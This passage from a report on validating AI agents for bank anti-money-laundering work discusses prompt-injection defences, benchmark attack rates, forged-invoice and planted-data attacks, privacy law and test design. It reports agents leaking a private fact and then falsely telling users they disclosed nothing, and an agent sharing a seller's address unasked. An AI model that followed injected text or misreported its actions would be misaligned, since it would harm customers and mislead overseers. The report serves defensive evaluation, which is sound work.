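The policy helped the older model a great deal, but GPT-6 Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and leaked data roughly as often as it did without the policy. If the bank's payment system refuses any transfer that a person hasn't approved, the agent can't make one even when it fails to request approval.

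Approval adds a delay and uses staff time, so the bank should reserve it for actions with lasting consequences. The approver can also be deceived. Someone who approves a message to Brackwater can check its wording and recipient, but may not know that the agent left out the key question.

### How well the defences perform in tests

Current models resist most known injections. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, which measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. According to OpenAI, that chance was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 1.0% overall and 0.0% for tasks that use tools, the category closest to a bank agent's work. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*,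 2026).

These rates count only attacks, so a model that refused every task would score perfectly. The developers also tested with different safeguards on, so small differences between their models are hard to interpret.

In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. An organised group with many accounts could make that many. But according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which discusses the previous model, such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on what the agent can do.

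Longer business tasks may be harder to protect. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark with tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

Adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their attempts after seeing the results, has shown that filters can stop known attacks but miss new ones. Anthropic therefore also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's injection detectors and in 12.80% with them. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 even with the detectors on.

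Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. Without the detectors, attacks also succeeded only when a safety filter had redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions. A bank should therefore ask its supplier which models can answer its requests, and test all of them.

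Defences outside the model often reduce how much work the agent completes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured both effects on two older models.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% | 25% | 35% |
| A filter that uses a language model to check incoming text | 12.5% | 75% | 5% | 35% |
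| CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL let through the fewest attacks but left about two-thirds of the tasks unfinished, and a bank would have to give those to analysts. The filter let through more attacks than CaMeL but didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. These were small models, and the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that CaMeL would leave fewer tasks unfinished with current ones.

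Results also depend on the choice of test cases. With no defence, GPT-4o mini resisted every attack in the original set, but 45% of attacks in a newly generated set succeeded. The sets had different tasks and attacks, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the increase, but it does show that a model with a perfect score on a fixed set may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

A filter can also be too strict. A bank's filter might block an honest letter asking a customer to disregard an earlier invoice. In tests on GPT-4o, *AgentVisor* (2026) found that agents protected by one injection detector completed only about 15% of their tasks. AgentVisor's own defence, which checks an agent's proposed actions, kept the success rate of indirect attacks below 1.7% while agents completed 63% to 78% of tasks.

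In May 2026, Yu, Sun and colleagues proposed a different kind of detector in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*. It looks at the whole sequence of an agent's actions, much as a card company looks at a series of purchases. After the agent proposes an action, and before the software carries it out, a small statistical model calculates a risk score from 42 features, including repeated refusals, recent contact with outside content, and how soon the agent sends an external message after reading a sensitive file. Depending on the score, the software allows, restricts or blocks the action.

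In 12,000 artificial sessions, split between training and testing, the detector stopped 92% of attacks before they did harm, compared with 15% for a baseline that checked each message separately. Each check took 4.6 milliseconds, so the detector would barely slow an agent down. It flagged only 66% of the points at which an attack was in progress, but one timely warning is enough to stop a session. Yu and colleagues don't report how many legitimate tasks it interrupted.

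That omission matters because 10% of its warnings were false even though half of the test sessions were attacks. If half of the individual checks also came from attacks, about 7% of the checks made outside attacks triggered false warnings. At that rate, a bank that ran 100,000 checks, 100 of them during attacks, would get 66 correct warnings and about 7,300 false ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data can't reflect the full variety of real attacks.

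The detector was also built to catch sequences such as reading a sensitive file and then sending it outside. An agent that reads a forged invoice and recommends closing the alert produces no such sequence.

### False evidence gets past these limits

These measures all restrict what the agent can do, but they don't establish whether a document is true. In tests on simulated tasks such as email and banking, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using planted false data succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and still 23% to 25% of the time under two versions of CaMeL.

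Suppose Brackwater sends a forged invoice for engine parts, with no instructions to the agent in it. Fixed code retrieves the right payments, and the agent opens no other file. The reading model extracts the amount correctly, the amount matches the ledger, and the quotation matches the page. The investigator receives a properly completed form that recommends closing the alert. Every limit has worked, but the investigator still needs evidence from an independent source to discover that the invoice is false.

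## Protecting customers' personal data

Limits on an agent's access can stop one customer from obtaining another's records, but they do less to protect the copies the bank itself makes. To investigate one alert, the agent's software copies parts of the customer's file into prompts, searches and logs, and other companies hold some of those copies.

### Where one customer's data goes

The table follows the personal data of Brackwater's director through an investigation. We assume the investigation takes place after July 2027 at a bank in the EU that uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers.

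| Copy | Who holds it | For how long | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | The bank | Five years after the relationship ends | Enough to impersonate the director |
| Prompt | The bank's software, which sends it to the model supplier | Minutes, unless a log keeps it | Details that the task did not need |
| Search query | The search company and the websites the agent opens | Their own terms decide | The director's name, and the fact that someone is checking it |
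| Text index (passages stored for retrieval) | The bank or a database supplier | Until someone deletes it | Passages that turn up in another customer's case |
| Model supplier's records | The supplier | Up to 30 days by default at OpenAI, with exceptions | Prompts and responses |
| Output | The bank's case system | As long as the source file, if it records how the bank assessed a suspicion | An accusation, perhaps a false one |
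| Log | The bank, sometimes a monitoring supplier | The same, if the bank needs it to explain the assessment | A second copy of the file that engineers can open |
| Reviewer feedback | The bank, and the product's supplier if the software sends it back | Until someone deletes it | The reviewer's suspicions in free text |
| Test set | Validators, perhaps outside consultants | Often years | Real cases that the bank has deleted elsewhere |

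Banks are most likely to forget the copies of customer data in the text index, the feedback and the test set, because investigators don't open these during a case. Each copy should carry the customer's reference number and a deletion date, so that software can find every copy when the bank has to delete or correct the data.

### How a web search can reveal an investigation

An adverse media search has to contain the customer's name, so the search company learns whom the bank is checking. If the query also includes "money laundering", the company learns the reason for the check.

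The supplier's privacy terms may not cover an agent's web searches. Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* warns developers that search queries leave the compliance and geographic boundary of Azure, its cloud service, and that Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum doesn't apply to them. For a different product, Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises in *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* to treat queries as confidential and not to train foundation models on them. A bank has to read the terms for the exact search tool it uses. In Copilot, Microsoft also removes details identifying the user and organisation from the query. This can hide which bank is searching, but the query still has to include the customer's name.

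If the agent opens Brackwater's own site from the bank's network the day after a large payment, the company's visitor records may also reveal the bank's interest.

An agent running on the bank's own computers can still reveal what it was asked through the sites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied an observer, such as an internet provider, who can see which sites an agent visits and when, but not the pages or prompts. The agent visited 70 to 140 sites per question, and the observer could use the pattern of visits to reconstruct over 73% of what the prompt asked for, by the researchers' measure of meaning. Countermeasures such as decoy searches reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. The prompts were general ones, so the 73% figure doesn't show how often an observer could identify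 a bank's customer.

Telling an agent to keep information private is also unreliable. *AgentTell* (2026) gave browsing agents a private fact and explicitly told them not to disclose it. The agents revealed it through their actions on another website in 61.1% of sessions, with no attacker involved. In 34.5% of those sessions, the agent falsely told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing.

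The search component should therefore not have access to the alert. Fixed code can give it only the name and the few details needed to distinguish between people who share that name, and keep words about the suspicion out of the query. The bank then has to sort through more irrelevant results, but it can do that internally. It can also search a licensed news archive on its own computers, and check all customers on a regular schedule so that the timing of a search doesn't reveal an alert.

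### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. For customer checks, this is usually the bank's legal obligation to carry them out. That basis covers only uses that are necessary to meet the obligation. It can cover testing the agent, but it would be hard to argue that it also covers a supplier training a general-purpose model on customers' files.

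Adverse media searches are designed to find data about criminal offences, which a private firm needs specific legal authority to process under Article 10 of the GDPR. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, will give banks that authority from July 2027 if they meet certain conditions. The data must relate to terrorist financing, money laundering or the crimes that produce the laundered money, and it must come from reliable sources. The bank must also have procedures to distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. An agent's output form should have a field for recording which of these applies, because a summary stating that a director "was involved in customs fraud" could describe any of the four.

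Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for individuals. A bank will usually need one for an agent that systematically evaluates thousands of customers. The bank must describe the data flows, explain why they are necessary and say how it will reduce the risks to customers, including the risk of accusing the wrong person.

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. SCHUFA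 argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

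Suppose a supplier's agent rates the director as high-risk, and the bank's staff refuse a personal account to almost everyone with that rating. The same reasoning could make the rating itself a decision under Article 22, even though an employee signed the refusal. The case was about a separate company's credit score, so how it applies to a bank's own agent is less certain. But a bank that relies on human approval should keep evidence that its reviewers sometimes overrule the agent. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not cover a refusal to open an account for Brackwater itself.

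In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a weaker Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the member states' compromise text dropped that change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, and the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

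### United States privacy law and the confidentiality of reports

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US financial privacy law, generally requires a bank to tell consumers before it shares their personal information with unaffiliated companies, and to let them opt out. Exceptions cover suppliers that process data for the bank, and sharing to prevent fraud or comply with the law, so a bank can usually send customer data to a model supplier without offering an opt-out. The supplier may not reuse the data freely, and regulators expect the bank to oversee how the supplier secures it. The Act has no equivalent of Article 22, and it protects only people who use financial services for personal or household purposes, so it doesn't cover Brackwater's business account.

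The rules on suspicious activity reports are much stricter and cover business customers too. Under the regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), a bank and its staff may not disclose a report or any information that would reveal that one exists. If someone subpoenas a report, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN. The ban also applies to any "agent" of the bank, meaning a person or company acting for it, not software. According to a 2010 notice in the Federal Register, the ban covers disclosure to outsiders in general, because a report disclosed to one of them may well reach the person it describes.

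The underlying payments and documents are not confidential in this way, as long as nobody involved learns of the report. It is therefore safer to send a model supplier Brackwater's payment history than a request to draft a report about it. The regulation has no express exception for technology suppliers. A bank that wants a hosted model to draft reports should get legal advice on whether the supplier counts as its agent, or draft them with a model inside its own systems. File names and log entries need the same care, because a folder named "reports filed" also reveals that reports exist.

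The EU's ban will be broader. From July 2027, a bank may not reveal to the customer or other third parties that it is assessing whether a transaction is suspicious, even if it never files a report.

### Long records and minimal copies

GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires banks to keep certain records unredacted for five years, and normally requires them to delete the personal data afterwards. American banks must keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years from filing.

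A bank can satisfy both principles by keeping one complete record and making the working copies as small as possible. Suppose the agent calls the model 30 times during an investigation, and each prompt includes the same 40-page file. A log of the full prompts would contain 30 copies of the file, or 1,200 pages. The EU rules let a bank store references instead of copies if the bank can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter that information. The log can therefore list which version of which page the agent read at each step. This doesn't work for news articles, which publishers can change or delete, so the bank needs its own copies of those.

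### Where to run the model

The bank can use the model developer's hosted service, rent the model through its own account with a cloud provider (often called a private cloud), or run a model on its own computers.

| | Developer's hosted service | Private cloud | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The developer's terms decide | The cloud provider's terms decide, and sometimes the developer's as well | The bank decides |
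| Use for training | Often off by default for business customers | Usually excluded by contract | Only if the bank trains the model |
| Location | The developer's data centres, with some choice of region | A region the bank chooses, though web searches may leave it | The bank's own premises or data centre |
| Audit rights | The bank has to negotiate them | The same, with the cloud provider | Full access to the system, but not to how the developer trained the model |
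| Capability | The newest models | Often the same models | Only models whose developers release them for download, which are usually weaker than the best hosted ones |

OpenAI does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some businesses "zero data retention", under which they do not store most prompts and responses. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its Console and Workbench from this arrangement, so Anthropic may store a real case that a bank's developer pastes into either tool to test a prompt. Anthropic also warns that zero data retention may not cover data that other websites process during a search.

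The terms can also change after a bank has built its system. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a retention requirement for its Fable and Mythos models that applied even to customers with zero-retention arrangements, including those who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. In September, after businesses complained, it began to back away from the requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new safeguards system would "eventually" give customers the protections of zero retention. During those three months, a bank with a strict retention policy might have had to use an older model, since using a private cloud would not have exempted it from the requirement.

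Self-hosting avoids this problem, but a weaker model may miss more launderers. A bank can choose separately for each task, for example using a hosted model to read public news and a self-hosted one to draft suspicious activity reports. It should test both on the same cases to measure how much accuracy it loses by self-hosting.

### What a supplier's breach exposed

Data can also leak from a supplier's own suppliers. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel, which provided analytics for OpenAI's developer website, discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset from its systems. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later, on 25 November. The lists below come from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

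| May have been in the stolen data | Not in the stolen data |
|---|---|
| Name and email address on the account | Chats, prompts and responses |
| Approximate location (city, state, country) | Requests sent through the programming interface, and usage data |
| Operating system and browser | Passwords, access keys and login tokens |
| Websites that had referred the user | Payment details |
| Organisation or user ID | Government identity documents |

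OpenAI first described the affected people as users of its programming interface. In December it clarified that they also included some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site.

For a bank with developer accounts, the stolen data would not have included anything from customers' files. But criminals could have used it to learn which employees worked on the bank's AI systems and how to reach them, which would help them write convincing fraudulent emails. OpenAI warned users about such emails and stopped using Mixpanel.

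A zero-retention contract for prompts would not have prevented this, because the data was about the people using the accounts. A bank should ask its supplier for a list of every company that receives data from it, including data about the bank's staff, and set a deadline for the supplier to report incidents. The GDPR gives the bank only 72 hours to notify the authorities once it learns of most personal data breaches.

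### Redaction, tokens and false matches

Redaction removes a detail from the copy the agent reads. A reversible token replaces the detail with a code, such as PERSON_7, and the bank keeps a separate table of what each code stands for. Tokens are more useful in an investigation because the agent can follow PERSON_7 through several documents, and software can restore the name in the final report. Tokenised records are still personal data for the bank, since it can reverse the tokens.

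Both methods can make matching less accurate. Suppose sanctions screening finds 1,000 near matches between customers and listed people, and five are real. The agent dismisses a match if the two birth years differ by more than one. If the birth years in the 995 false matches are random and spread evenly over about 50 years, the agent will keep roughly 6% of them, or 60, by chance.

| What the agent receives | False matches sent to investigators | Real matches sent to investigators |
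|---|---|---|
| Birth years | About 60 | 5 |
| No birth years, and it escalates every uncertain case | 995 | 5 |
| No birth years, and it dismisses half the cases at random | About 498 | 2 or 3 |

Tokens don't help here, because DATE_4 and DATE_9 show only that two dates differ, not whether they are one year apart or thirty. Tokens also hide the similarity between names, since the two spellings in the libel case, Mkrtchyan and Mktrchyan, would normally get unrelated tokens.

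The bank can keep the birth year and remove the day and month. Alternatively, fixed software can compare the full details before replacing them, and report to the agent only that the names are similar and the birth years differ by eight. Passport and account numbers are easier to tokenise, because the agent only needs to know whether two of them match.

Removing names doesn't make a file anonymous. A supplier that reads about a ship-engine company part-owned by a deputy transport minister's sister could probably work out who she is.

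### Correcting a false match without revealing a report

If the agent mistakes a customer for a criminal, the customer needs to know about the error to correct it. The GDPR gives people the right to see and correct their data, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22.

In a case about the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet, a telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the judgment, explains that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If a firm believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much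 the customer may see.

That kind of explanation would also help a launderer, as would the results of counterfactual checks on alerts. The bank can reduce the conflict by explaining facts about identity but not its criteria for detecting suspicious payments. If it refuses the director a personal account because of a newspaper story, it can identify the story and ask for evidence that it is about someone else.

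The bank can't be as open when the mistake is part of an investigation into suspicious payments. If it told customers when there was no report about them, refusing to answer would reveal that there was one. The bank should therefore give every customer who asks the same neutral reply. Staff should still check any evidence of mistaken identity that a customer sends, even if they can't say how they are using it.

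When the bank confirms a mistake, it has to correct every working copy, including the text index, the case notes and the labels in the test set. If it corrects only the source file, the agent may retrieve the old passage from the index and repeat the mistake. The bank should also keep the original assessment with a dated correction attached, because it may have to show the authorities what it believed at the time.

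## Validating the agent before it goes live

The bank uses the test set to measure how often the agent clears a launderer, so a wrong label in that set can also distort the decision to launch. Validators need to know how often the agent errs on ordinary cases and what happens when someone tries to make it err.

Teams validating an agent before it goes live have few published examples to follow. The closest is a case study from the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It describes how the testing firm Resaro examined FinMate, an assistant that drafts alert narratives and answers investigators' questions. Resaro spent about 120 hours on the work, and FinMate's developer, Tookitaki, spent another 30. The case study explains the tests but gives no scores. Resaro used invented data because it had no client records, and its misuse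 tests covered improper requests from staff, not manipulation by customers.

No bank or supervisor appears to have published a validation of an alert agent that both reports its miss rate on real cases and tests whether customers can manipulate it. The four case studies in HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) cover customer risk assessment, risk monitoring, a face watch list and money mules instead.

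### A test plan for the whole system

The three classic parts of validation still work as headings for the plan, although the work under each is different for an agent.

| Part of validation | Work due before launch | A question about Brackwater's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the design | Check that the task suits a language model, review inputs and permissions, and find out which components the result depends on | Does the recommendation change if the agent can't see the invoice? |
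| Comparison of outputs with outcomes | Run the agent on cases with known answers, with and without manipulated material | Does it escalate the $1.9 million? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Save the test results as a baseline, set the limits that will trigger action, and check the logs | Would the bank notice a rise in wrong closures? |

The bank has to test the model together with its instructions, tools and search index. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the prompt and context. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) finds that the software around a fixed model changes how well the model complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models. A supplier's scores for the bare model can help a bank draw up a shortlist, but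 they are weak evidence of how the finished agent will perform.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends rerunning a case with one component changed. The position paper, from the consultancy Prometeia, reports no new experiment, but the method is practical. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends closing Brackwater's alert. If the error disappears when software gives the agent the correct payments directly, the agent's retrieval is at fault, and the bank would gain little by buying a better model. If the error remains, the validators should look at the model and its instructions.

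Validators also need to check the steps the agent took to reach its answer. IMDA's October 2026 guide to testing agents makes the same point, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent handling an online sale. The agent gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it had arranged a visit.

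### Choosing the test cases

| Group | Where the cases come from | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed suspicious cases | Convictions, confirmed mule accounts, and past reports that a second reviewer agrees with | The miss rate |
| Innocent lookalikes | Closed alerts with solid independent evidence, such as a real engine dealer that sold a large batch | The false alarm rate |
| Rare crime types | Investigators' reconstructions of published cases | Weaknesses that an average hides |
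| Other languages | Original documents as well as translations | Whether results in English carry over |
| Recent cases | Alerts from after the model's release | Whether the agent reasons or remembers |
| Damaged files | Real files with missing, misspelled or contradictory entries | Whether the agent admits that it doesn't know |

Resaro's 400 narrative tests included 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors, such as negative ages and mismatched fields. The other 200 were in English and covered alerts with small, medium and large numbers of people.

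The bank needs to test the agent on recent cases because the model's training data may have included reports of an old laundering scandal, in which case the model may recognise the names. Suppliers often don't disclose their training data, so the bank can't check whether it covers a particular case. The bank can instead use cases that happened after the model's release, because a fixed version of the model can't have been trained on them.

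The answer can also leak in through the agent's tools. If validators test the agent today on an alert from 2024, a web search may return news of the customer's arrest in 2025, and the customer file may contain the investigator's final decision. Validators should restore the file to its state on the day of the alert and use software to limit search results to those published before that day. Torres and colleagues similarly sorted alerts by date, tested on the latest 20%, and let the agent retrieve past cases only from the training portion.

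Invented cases have known answers and contain no customer data, but they may be too easy. If a language model writes them, they may reflect assumptions about laundering similar to the agent's. Experienced investigators should therefore write or correct them. In the wider pilot that included FinMate, human experts proved essential at every stage of testing, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The validators should also keep part of the test set secret from the developers and the supplier, who could otherwise tune the agent to it.

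### Past decisions as an answer key

A bank's largest supply of labelled cases is its analysts' past decisions, but these include the analysts' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 past alerts were truly suspicious, and analysts reported 900 and wrongly closed 100. The agent escalates 850 of the 900 but only 20 of the 100, because the explanations that misled the analysts also mislead the agent.

| | According to past decisions | In fact |
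|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts | 900 | 1,000 |
| Suspicious alerts that the agent misses | 50 | 130 |
| Miss rate | 5.6% | 13% |

Scoring the agent against the answer key leaves out more than half of the misses. It also counts the agent's 20 correct escalations as false alarms, so tuning the agent to the key would train it to repeat the analysts' errors.

To correct the answer key, two experienced investigators should reassess each case without seeing the earlier decision, and a third should settle disagreements. The cases must include a random sample of closed alerts, because those include the ones analysts wrongly dismissed. The investigators should judge whether each alert deserved a report, since the bank rarely learns whether the customer was guilty.

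Reviewers will remain unsure about some cases. If their labels are wrong for 3% of cases, the test can't support a claim that the agent misses fewer than 1%. The bank should therefore report results separately for cases that a court or another outside source has confirmed.

### How many suspicious cases the test needs

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the agent's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent suspicious cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

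(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no misses, the bound is 1.0002% for 298 cases and 0.997% for 299, so 299 is the fewest cases that can support a claim of less than 1%.

| Suspicious cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Only suspicious cases count towards *n*. If 5% of alerts should be reported, a random sample needs about 5,980 alerts to contain 299 suspicious ones. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,990 hours. The bank can save time by starting from past reports, but these cover the cases its analysts found easiest to recognise.

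The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If 12 of the 299 involve human trafficking, the bound for trafficking alone is 22.1%. Related cases also provide less evidence, so 299 alerts from three criminal networks may tell the bank little more than three unrelated cases would.

If the agent misses one of the 299 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%, and the bank would need 473 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring it back below 1%. The validators should set the number of cases in advance, because a bank that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will overstate its confidence. If developers repair the agent, the validators need new cases to retest it, because the developers have seen the answers to the original 299.

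### Why the bound fails against a launderer

The formula assumes that future cases will resemble a random draw from the test population, but a launderer chooses the case the agent will see.

Suppose the agent catches every launderer except those who use one particular false explanation, which appears in one suspicious case in 1,000. A random sample of 299 suspicious cases has a 74% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the agent would get a perfect score. The bound would still be correct, since the overall miss rate is 0.1%. But anyone who discovers the explanation can use it to evade the agent every time.

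A larger sample would probably include this explanation, but it couldn't include ones that launderers haven't invented yet. Testing on ordinary cases, however many, can't establish the most that a determined attacker could achieve. The bank can instead measure how much effort an attack takes by giving skilled testers a fixed number of days and recording how many attempts they need. If the testers fail, that is evidence only about what those testers can do in that amount of time.

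### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the agent investigates the same case twice, once with manipulated material and once without. Everything else stays the same, including the model version and the tool results, so the validators can attribute a consistent difference to the manipulation. A third version with harmless text about as long as the manipulated material is useful because a longer file alone may change the result.

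The table shows how validators might score Brackwater's alert. The results are invented.

| Version of the file | Recommendation | Tools called | Data touched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Escalate | Payments, ownership | Brackwater's file | Baseline |
| Harmless extra page | Escalate | Payments, ownership | Brackwater's file | Pass |
| False invoice | Close | Payments only | Brackwater's file | Fail: the agent accepted the customer's word and stopped looking |
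| Injected instruction | Escalate | Payments, ownership, request for another customer's file | Brackwater's file; the database refused the request | Fail by the model; pass by the access limit |

If the validators scored only the agent's recommendation, the injected instruction would seem to have had no effect. By also recording the refused request, they can see that the bank is relying on the database permission alone to block it.

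Validators should count how many cases change, as well as comparing totals. Suppose they test 200 suspicious cases, each with an original file and a manipulated version. The agent escalates 190 of the original files and 170 of the manipulated ones, a difference of 20. Comparing each pair may show that 22 cases changed from "escalate" to "close" and two changed the other way. If two runs on the original files differ in only three cases, normal variation can't explain the 22, and the validators can examine what those cases have in common.

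The pairs should cover each place where an outsider's words reach the agent, and should include both false evidence and injected instructions. Some should include attempts to make an innocent customer look guilty. Testers should revise their attempts after seeing the results. They should run all the tests in an isolated copy of the system with invented customers, so that a successful attack can't reach a real record or send a real message.

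### Repeat runs

The same agent can give different answers about the same file. Fu and colleagues record tool calls because agents starting from identical clues may follow different paths or stop at different points. Setting the model's randomness to its lowest level reduces the variation but may not remove it, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

Running 100 cases three times each still counts as only 100 independent cases in the formula, because an explanation that misleads the agent once will often mislead it again. Repeats are for finding borderline cases, and a few may not be enough. An agent that escalates a certain alert in 80% of runs will escalate it in all five of five repeats about a third of the time.

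Customers can exploit variation between runs. Suppose the software reruns the agent whenever Brackwater sends another document, and each run has a 20% chance of recommending closure. After three runs, the chance that at least one has recommended closure is 49%, even if the documents are worthless. A fixed rule can prevent this by keeping the alert escalated until an investigator decides otherwise. Validators should test that rule as part of the system.

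### Names and nationalities

Matched pairs can also reveal unfair treatment. According to MAS's review of bank practices, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), banks usually list protected characteristics such as race and gender, identify the groups at risk, measure whether the system puts them at a disadvantage, and justify any use of those characteristics. A bank that gets its language model from a supplier can't inspect the training data for these characteristics, so it has to test the agent's behaviour.

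Validators can take innocent files and change only the customer's name to one common in another ethnic group. Suppose the agent escalates 50 of 500 files with the original names and 65 with the new ones, because 20 files change from "close" to "escalate" and five change the other way. If the names made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 250 tests. The bank should find the cause before launch.

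Nationality is harder to test because money-laundering rules sometimes require stricter checks on customers with links to high-risk countries. Changing the nationality in a test case should alter the result only where the bank's written policy requires it. For both tests, the search tool has to return the same saved pages for each name, or the validators will be measuring differences in news coverage.

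Unequal error rates also matter for security. If the agent misses more suspicious cases when names come from a non-Latin alphabet, a criminal network can open its accounts under such names.

### Whether each source supports the statement

An agent can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. In the best system that Torres and colleagues tested, 98% of citations referred to evidence the agent had actually received, but the cited evidence contained the relevant names and figures for only 88% of sentences. At that rate, a narrative of 25 sentences would have three without proper support.

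Even the 88% figure overstates how many sentences are true, because a sentence that repeats a false invoice would pass the check. A person has to judge whether the source justifies the conclusion and whether the customer wrote the source.

The test plan should also include counterfactual checks, which change the evidence to see whether the agent's reasoning changes with it. When Torres and colleagues removed an important source, their best system stopped citing it and adjusted its reasoning 76% of the time, so its recommendations didn't always depend on the evidence it cited.

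### Who should do the testing

The MAS review found that one bank required independent validation for all its AI, with more rigour for riskier uses. Most other banks required it only for higher-risk AI and accepted peer review for the rest, often by another development team with the same managers. An agent that recommends closing alerts belongs in the higher-risk group. Independent validation matters here because a delayed launch affects the managers' targets, while a missed launderer may have no consequences for them.

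Automated checking inside the product is no substitute for validating the agent before it goes live. Naik and colleagues built a checking agent into their drafting system, but it relies partly on findings from the agents whose work it assesses. If those agents misread a payment, the checking agent may repeat the error.

Validators may still want to use a language model as a judge to score thousands of free-text answers. Payzun and colleagues list ways this goes wrong, including bias towards long answers, confident references and output from the same family of models. Several judges can also agree on a wrong answer because they share blind spots. The bank should compare the judge's scores with those of experts and send disagreements to a person. For adversarial tests, software with fixed rules should score the agent's recommendation and its use of tools and data, because the manipulated text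 could influence the judge as well as the agent.

Resaro used a language model to extract facts from each FinMate draft and ordinary software to compare many of those facts with the known answers. Resaro had to write its own extraction code because the drafts had no consistent structure. An agent that fills in set fields takes less work to test.

### Getting evidence from suppliers

New guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) hold financial institutions accountable for AI in their services even when another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026. Institutions should meet the first expectations by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial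 sector* (2026). In 2027, MAS will consult on further guidance for agents.

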